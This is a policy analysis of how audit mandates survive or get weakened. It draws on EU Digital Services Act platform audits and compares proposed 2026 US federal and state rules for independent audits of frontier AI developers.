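The audit requirement was in the Commission's first proposal, in December 2020, and survived the negotiations. Amendments in the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022) would have required the Commission to publish a list of vetted auditors and award a "seal of excellence" to platforms with positive reports. Neither measure reached the final law, but legislators added detailed rules on auditor independence. An auditor can't sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the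 same platform for more than ten years in a row. Parliament and the member states agreed on the text in April 2022, and the committee in charge approved the deal by 36 votes to 5, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve interinstitutional agreement on DSA*.

The Commission weakened the audits most when it later wrote detailed rules for them. Deloitte, which audits some of the platforms, reported that the final rules based the audit criteria on each platform's internal benchmarks, as many auditors and platforms had requested. The rules removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria, though auditors can still comment on the platform's choices. Auditors still had to give reasonable assurance, but only that a platform had met standards it had largely chosen itself.

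### What the platform audits found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares auditors' opinions on individual legal duties in the first two rounds of audits. KPMG also audits platforms.

| Auditors' opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 72% | 79% |
| **Positive with comments** | 17% | 15% |
| **Negative** | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, the auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion, which a service can receive for failing a few duties even if it meets most of them. The most common failure was not promptly telling users what had been decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision.

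The improvement is harder to interpret because the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion, so a platform's results can improve when its auditor stops giving opinions. This happened at X, formerly Twitter. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on duties to manage systemic risks. X refused to follow its recommendations and hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was investigating, and KPMG found no negative opinions on X's individual duties that year.

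BDO was following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. These three firms did 17 of the first 19 audits. They argue that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. That is a good reason to be cautious about drawing a definite conclusion, but auditors could still report what they had found, as FTI did. Albert suspects that the firms also fear being sued if the Commission later disagrees with them.

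*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) shows how much these audits can leave out. In its first audit of Facebook, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions, including the central ones on systemic risk. Its contract with Meta said it would not offer legal interpretations, so it often copied the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions. For example, Facebook temporarily blocks users who "frequently" post illegal content, which Meta defines as seven violations in a year. In its audit of YouTube, EY checked how the company had assessed its risks, but said it gave no assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms.

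The DSA audits also have defenders. Zornetta (2026) considers them one of the law's most significant innovations because nobody could previously verify what platforms said about themselves. A Commission official told MLex that auditors had carried out the first round "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting problems. Even Holznagel values the published benchmarks, since outsiders can now see that Facebook counts 72 hours as "timely" and can dispute that standard.

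*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round of audits, Pornhub's auditor, FTI, found for the second year running that the site was failing to protect minors. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age. A platform that rejects an auditor's recommendation must explain why, but only the Commission can force it to change. Pornhub's case at least shows that an auditor can repeat a serious criticism and keep the client.

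### Testing five possible protections

The three mandates suggest five features that might protect an audit requirement. Each also appears in a mandate that legislators or officials weakened.

| Feature | Lasted with it | Weakened despite it |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders who need the result** | Company accounts | Audits of internal controls |
| **Market access that depends on the check** | Company accounts, EU emissions | Aircraft certification |
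| **Few, large companies covered** | Online platforms | California's SB 53 |
| **An organized auditing profession** | Company accounts, online platforms | EU sustainability reports |
| **Detail in the statute** | Online platforms | EU sustainability reports |

Investors need audited accounts, and directors and underwriters need them even more. Investors also supported strict rules on internal controls, but Congress exempted small companies from getting an auditor's opinion on those controls. This requirement may have been easier to weaken because investors still had audited accounts and could manage without the opinion. People who use an audit seem to protect the part they can't do without much more reliably than any addition to it. This helps explain why AI safety audits are vulnerable, since the public could benefit from them without ever using a report to make a decision.

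When companies can't sell a product until it passes a check, they have a reason to keep the check running, but also to make it quick. Boeing needed FAA certificates, but it lobbied for manufacturers to do more of the certifying. Tying sales to a check therefore does more to keep the check in place than to keep it independent. In Illinois, by contrast, an AI developer that skips its audit may be fined but can keep selling its models.

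When an audit mandate covers only a few large companies, opponents can't argue that it will ruin small ones. SB 53 was limited in this way but still lost its audit clause in six weeks, probably because a small group of rich companies can also organize easily. Mandates can also last without this limit. Thousands of companies must have their accounts audited, and thousands of European plants must have their emissions verified.

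A profession that earns fees from a mandate has a reason to defend it. Accountants had this reason to defend the EU's sustainability reporting mandate, but the EU still cut it back. Auditors who have influence may use it to make their own work safer. In the platform audits, they asked for criteria based on the client's benchmarks and agreed among themselves when to withhold opinions. That largely fits the earlier prediction that a duty to be audited will outlast strict rules for auditors. The DSA's independence rules are an exception so far, perhaps because they are in the law itself.

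Detail in a statute limits what officials can change. The DSA sets out the requirements for auditor independence in detail but leaves the audit criteria open enough for the Commission to base them on platforms' benchmarks. Detail does much less to stop legislators, who can rewrite it. The EU's sustainability law set a 2028 deadline for stronger assurance standards, and lawmakers deleted that deadline. The American acts of 1933 and 1934 said very little about how to do an audit, yet they have lasted more than 90 years.

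None of the five features is enough to make an audit mandate last, but some may be enough in combination. Audits of company accounts had users, a link to market access and a profession to carry them out, and most large companies were already paying for them. Removing the requirement would have saved those companies little and made it harder for them to raise money. The platform audits had no comparable history, and the Commission's power to fine platforms does more to sustain these audits than any demand from users.

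### The trouble with studying survivors

Even a feature that all the survivors shared might have done nothing to protect them. Suppose legislators create 100 audit mandates, 80 with the support of an organized profession and 20 without it. If 16 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 survive, the survival rate is 20 percent in both groups, so the support made no difference. But someone who studies only the survivors will see that 80 percent of them had this support and may conclude that it helps.

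Comparing mandates that lasted with those that were weakened reduces this problem, but the cases here are still a poor sample, because people write about audit mandates that failed publicly or became important and tend to ignore those that quietly continued or disappeared. The comparisons can show that a feature doesn't guarantee survival, but not how much it improves the odds.

The platform audits are also newer than the accounts audit, which has survived many changes of government. They have existed under only one Commission president. Coffee's account of reform and retreat suggests that mandates are harder to keep once the public concern that prompted them has faded. That may not have happened yet for the platform audits, because child safety online still gets a lot of attention in Europe.

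### Lasting because it asks little

An audit mandate can last because it works well or because it hardly affects companies. The 1934 requirement, the oldest and most secure of these mandates, may have achieved little at first. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that it raised the share of companies with audits by at most 8 percentage points. They compared companies that had to start getting audits with those that already had auditors, and found no significant change in their market value or in how easily investors could trade their shares.

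The audits themselves may still have been useful, since companies had been buying them voluntarily for decades, presumably because investors valued them. The study can't rule out that the law increased trust in every company at once, which a comparison between companies would miss, though its authors think this is less likely. It also covers only the early years, before auditors had to count the inventory.

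The result offers limited reassurance about AI audits. Companies bought financial audits because investors who doubted their accounts could put their money elsewhere. People an AI model might harm often have no such leverage over its developer. A mandate that only requires what developers already do voluntarily would probably be easy to keep, but it would add little protection.

Legislators who can't get a demanding audit may still want a modest one that others can strengthen. After the McKesson & Robbins fraud, the accounting profession made inventory checks and letters to customers standard, and after Enron, Congress put auditors under a public regulator. Both reforms built on a requirement that was already in place. The Commission could strengthen the platform audits in the same way, by rewriting the rules on criteria and telling auditors whether they may withhold opinions during an investigation.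 Albert found that by late 2025, after two rounds of audits, the Commission had still not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold opinions.

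## How current AI audit proposals try to avoid being weakened

Legislators wrote most of the 2026 AI audit proposals after bills in California and New York had lost their audit clauses. Several of them would make one kind of weakening harder but still allow another.

### California and Virginia start with the auditors

Critics of the Illinois law complained that nobody certifies AI auditors or has written standards for them. Three state laws passed in 2026 deal with that gap. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by an advocacy group that advised legislators on such bills, describes them:

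- California's SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would check AI developers.
- California's AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study IVOs and recommend a law for licensing them. Legislators could have a licensing bill in front of them early in 2027.

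None of these laws requires developers to hire an auditor. On their own, they could end up like EMAS, the EU's voluntary environmental scheme, which created a profession of verifiers but never became compulsory. But an Illinois law will create demand for AI auditors from 2028, and California's working groups could supply the standards that the Illinois law presupposes. An Illinois auditor who ignored those standards would be expected to explain why.

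Who sits in the groups matters a great deal. In the EU's platform audits, audit firms followed their own industry group's guidance on when to withhold an opinion. California's groups will also have little existing material to work from. The Transparency Coalition says the only generally recognized guide to managing AI risk is a voluntary framework that NIST, the federal standards institute, released in 2023 and is now updating. Legislators are using it as a baseline, but a guide to good practice is usually too general for an auditor to conclude that anyone has failed to meet it.

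AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors could create a bottleneck like the one in offshore drilling if California opens its registry late or lists very few firms. Developers could then truthfully say that they had nobody to hire. A registry that accepts almost everyone avoids this problem, but registration is then weak evidence of an auditor's quality.

Audit reforms have often ended in a study, as the Franken amendment did. Virginia's study is more likely to lead to reform because the commission must recommend a licensing law and legislators expect the result within months.

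### Audits in exchange for a freeze on state laws

On June 4, 2026, eight days after the Illinois House passed SB 315, two members of Congress, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

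The draft would have required audits twice a year for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. IVOs licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would have done the audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that the draft took the main distinguishing feature of the Illinois bill and greatly expanded it, while also shielding the IVOs from liability.

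In return, states would have lost the power to make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the freeze would have lasted until the end of 2029, and the first two years of Illinois audits would probably not have happened.

Audits by licensed firms every six months would have been stricter than the Illinois requirement, so this trade wasn't obviously a weakening. The danger was that the country would have had only one audit mandate. If Congress or CAISI had later loosened it, or CAISI had been slow to license audit firms, no state could have required its own audits until the freeze ended.

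Labor unions and consumer advocates were among the critics of the draft federal AI bill, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a party split between members who wanted to compromise and members who wanted sweeping regulation. Republican Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

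Much of this anger was about the freeze. Preemption can win over companies that would otherwise fight an audit, but it also draws opposition from people who don't object to audits, such as defenders of states' rights. An audit clause in such a package can fail because of objections to preemption.

### The two checks in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised plan on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The plan, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates two jobs that most audit bills combine or confuse.

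| | Compliance audit | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Who needs it** | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| **Who does it** | A competent outside firm | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| **What it asks** | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
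| **How often** | Every year | At least every six months |
| **When it starts** | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the department first licenses an IVO able to take the work |

Both checks apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Counting spending as well as revenue closes a gap in the Illinois law, which would not require an audit of a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI and earned $100 million over three years.

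The compliance audit follows the Illinois clause closely, including its ban on result-based fees and its test of whether the developer "substantially complied". The main improvement is a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A developer that went 60 days without an auditor could owe $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. State attorneys general could also sue, so enforcement would not depend on one office's willingness to act. The bill also seems to let federal officials see the full report. One clause gives them a redacted copy, but another requires the developer to send the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted version of anything it has redacted, and a developer could exploit this inconsistency.

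The assessment is much more ambitious, because it covers whether a developer's protections are adequate, which compliance audits leave out. If an IVO finds, for example, that protections against helping with biological weapons are inadequate, it has to send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording first. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate.

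If the IVO thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can order the developer to stop using or offering the model, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. If the danger is real but not imminent, the developer must respond to the recommendations, but the bill doesn't require it to follow them, though the department's rules could make some corrections compulsory.

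A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A lenient IVO could pass almost any model by assuming large benefits, such as faster discovery of medicines. Even a strict IVO would have trouble estimating the risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to are still notoriously hard to build, and that experts hardly agree on what the key risks are.

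### Where the July bill could have been weakened

The start date for assessments is the bill's most obvious weak point. The department has 180 days to write its licensing rules, but if it never licenses an IVO with room for a client, no developer ever needs an assessment. An administration that opposed assessments could prevent them by licensing nobody, without repealing anything or answering public comments. The compliance audit would still begin on time because it doesn't depend on licensing. This gives some protection, although the audit is less demanding than the assessment.

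Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. The bill lists gains in algorithmic efficiency among the factors to consider, which is odd because they are a reason to lower the thresholds. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. The power to raise thresholds can only shrink the mandate, and the SEC's use of its definitions to exempt more companies from section 404(b) suggests that agencies do use such powers.

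Large developers would pay fees that cover only the cost of registering them. Licensing IVOs and reading their reports would depend on money that Congress approves each year, so a later Congress could underfund that work.

The bill would also override state laws on outside audits, incident reports, and transparency about catastrophic risk. Unlike the June draft's freeze, the override has no end date. It also has no delayed start, so state requirements would presumably lapse as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year before the federal framework and audit were due. During that year, nothing would replace California's requirement to publish a safety framework.

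Many advocates of audits liked the bill anyway. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, welcomed it as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. The consumer group Public Knowledge called it the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more reserved.

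In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the July bill, including the audits. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But the bill would also have given OpenAI a single national set of rules, so it is unclear from this endorsement whether the company would support the same audits if states could add to them.

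The bill went to two House committees on the day of its introduction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Congress never voted on it.

### The draft that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft required outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could be paid by the developer as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act.

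Critics concentrated on three differences from that act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, set them out.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and would need no license that an official could revoke. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The cheap audits in Gujarat support his prediction, but the auditors there held state certificates, so licensing alone wouldn't solve the problem. Licensing helps mainly because an official can take the license away.

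The draft would also give an evaluator's warning less weight than the FRONTIER Act does. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model first and defend the decision afterward. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before acting, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

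The draft would override state laws on transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including the Illinois law that Anthropic supported in May. It would also stop the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators, so if the evaluations were poor, only Congress could fix them. Purser argued that a law that displaces state rules should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time".

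One argument for the court's role is that a government that can halt a company's main product without a judge's approval can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim accepts that Anthropic had been the target of "a capricious executive branch". But a bill could require a judge's approval and still make developers hire licensed auditors instead of self-certified evaluators. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

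Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. The proposal was a draft, and companies often ask for more than they expect to get, but it still shows that a developer can publicly support audits while proposing a version with few of the features that make them independent.

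### Three bills that leave state laws alone

By early December, Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which it calls a remarkable shift.

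The shift may reflect the summer's incidents with AI agents, the hostile reaction to the June draft, or Democratic gains in the November elections. It also seems to have lost the revised bill the formal backing of Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking. It is unclear from reports whether preemption is the reason.

The revised FRONTIER Act still relies on IVOs, but it is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its auditors would have to use more of their own judgment about what is safe, which makes the choice of auditor more important.

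The MONITOR Act also uses IVOs but requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Developers would therefore want the checks done, and done quickly, as aircraft manufacturers do with certification. If a new model would bring in $50 million a day, a one-month wait would cost the developer $1.5 billion in revenue, hundreds of times the likely cost of the audit.

The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators instead of private auditors. They would work inside the companies and test models before the developer used them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. It would set binding standards, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican.

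Government evaluators don't depend on a client for next year's fee. But Colonel Carter doubted in 1933 that Washington could hire enough good auditors, and the same doubt applies to AI because companies can pay far more than a government agency. An administration could also weaken government evaluation by leaving posts empty, and outsiders might not notice.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay also gives opponents time to ask for a further one, as small American companies did with section 404(b).

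None of the three will pass in its current form, because bills lapse when a Congress ends and this one ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control, with a Republican president who can veto them.

### The White House's December deadline

The nearest date for audits of AI developers comes from the White House. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on AI safety, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, formally adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force and the companies agreed on some.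 Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

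No statute or regulation supports these dates, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law. The companies' pledges are voluntary, the accord carries no penalties, and Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding". A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a case for deceiving customers or investors, but that would punish the false claim, not the missing audit.

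The accord would also be very easy to withdraw, and a company can leave it just as easily. The EPA needed almost three years to repeal its 2017 audit rule, but the White House published the accord's deadlines on a social media account and could drop them the same way. It could also keep the deadlines and stop asking about them, which would attract even less attention.

The commitment to hire an auditor leaves most components of an audit open. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor has no set date for finishing, so a signed contract would be enough to meet the December deadline. That deadline also falls a month before the internal standards the auditors might be expected to check are due. OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside assessors working inside their companies and may be able to meet the commitment by citing them.

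The accord's advantage is speed. Six companies are due to have auditors within weeks, while a federal law passed in 2027 would probably produce no audits before 2028. Those appointments would make it harder to argue that qualified auditors don't exist, and if the companies publish any results, legislators could learn something about cost and access.

But the accord could also become an argument against a compulsory audit, as EMAS did in the EU. AI companies may tell the new Congress that they already have auditors. The reply would depend on details the accord doesn't settle, such as whether the auditor can see internal records and whether anyone outside the company reads the report.

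### Choices that rest on evidence and choices that rest on argument

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 | Who checks developers | State audit laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Great American AI Act** | June discussion draft, replaced by later bills | Licensed IVOs | Frozen for three years |
| **FRONTIER Act (July)** | Sent to committee | Outside auditors and licensed IVOs | Overridden |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Under revision | Self-certified evaluators | Overridden |
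| **FRONTIER Act (revised)** | Before Congress | IVOs | Stronger laws stay |
| **MONITOR Act** | Before Congress | IVOs | Stronger laws stay |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Stronger laws stay |
| **White House accord** | In effect but voluntary | Auditors that companies hire | Not affected |

The best evidence concerns who appoints and pays the auditor, which a randomized experiment in Gujarat tested, but legislators have used this evidence least. The July FRONTIER bill, the Anthropic draft and the White House accord all let the developer choose its auditor. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This resembles the rechecks in Gujarat, but those were routine and random, while the Under Secretary's power is discretionary. Changing "may require" to "shall require, for a random sample" would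 bring the bill much closer to the tested design and still let developers keep auditors who know them. The experiment measured pollution and tested several changes at once, so its results don't transfer perfectly to AI audits.

Legislators can judge only from past cases how much to put in the statute and when to start. The offshore drilling rule and New York City's hiring law both suggest that a duty shouldn't depend on an agency acting first. The compliance audit in the July bill follows that lesson, but the assessment still depends on an agency. Requiring developers to use an unlicensed but independent firm as a fallback would fix this. Fixed start dates have a weaker record, since EU legislators postponed the ones for sustainability reports, but legislators at least have to vote to change a date set in law.

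The evidence for funding audit supervisors through fees comes mostly from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and a Senate rule did more to save the board than its fee did. The argument for fees is still sensible, because without them an agency that licenses auditors could lose its budget even if the audit law stayed the same.

Whether states should be free to go further is mainly a matter of argument. Companies have a real interest in one set of rules, since ten different state audits of the same developer would waste money and expose its secrets to more people. A federal law could limit this duplication by making states accept one audit report for the requirements they share, as Illinois already would for an equivalent federal audit. One example, directly about AI audits, supports letting states go further. Illinois was able to mandate audits by building on laws that California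 and New York had passed without them. If either of those states' legislatures had set the rules for the whole country in 2025, there would be no audit mandate to preserve.

Making a check a condition of release has precedent in older mandates, but the 737 MAX showed that it can put pressure on the people doing the check. In the EU's carbon market, a plant without a satisfactory report can't transfer allowances, but it can go on making cement. Blocking a model's release would cost its developer much more, so the auditor would face more pressure. A condition of release therefore needs stronger independence rules than an ordinary yearly audit.

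Protecting auditors from lawsuits has the least evidence behind it. The July FRONTIER bill would make licensed IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless a victim could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters can argue that no small firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, so few would enter the market without immunity. That is plausible but untested. The Securities Act of 1933 instead exposed auditors to investors' lawsuits, and its audit mandate has lasted.

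Under the July bill, the threat of losing a license would have to keep auditors careful. The department must revoke an IVO's license if models it approved turn out not to be adequately protected, unless the IVO had warned about the problem. But with only two or three licensed IVOs, revoking a license could leave developers without an assessor, so officials might hesitate. Congress could cap an auditor's liability at some multiple of its fee instead of removing it, so that a careless auditor would still risk losing money.
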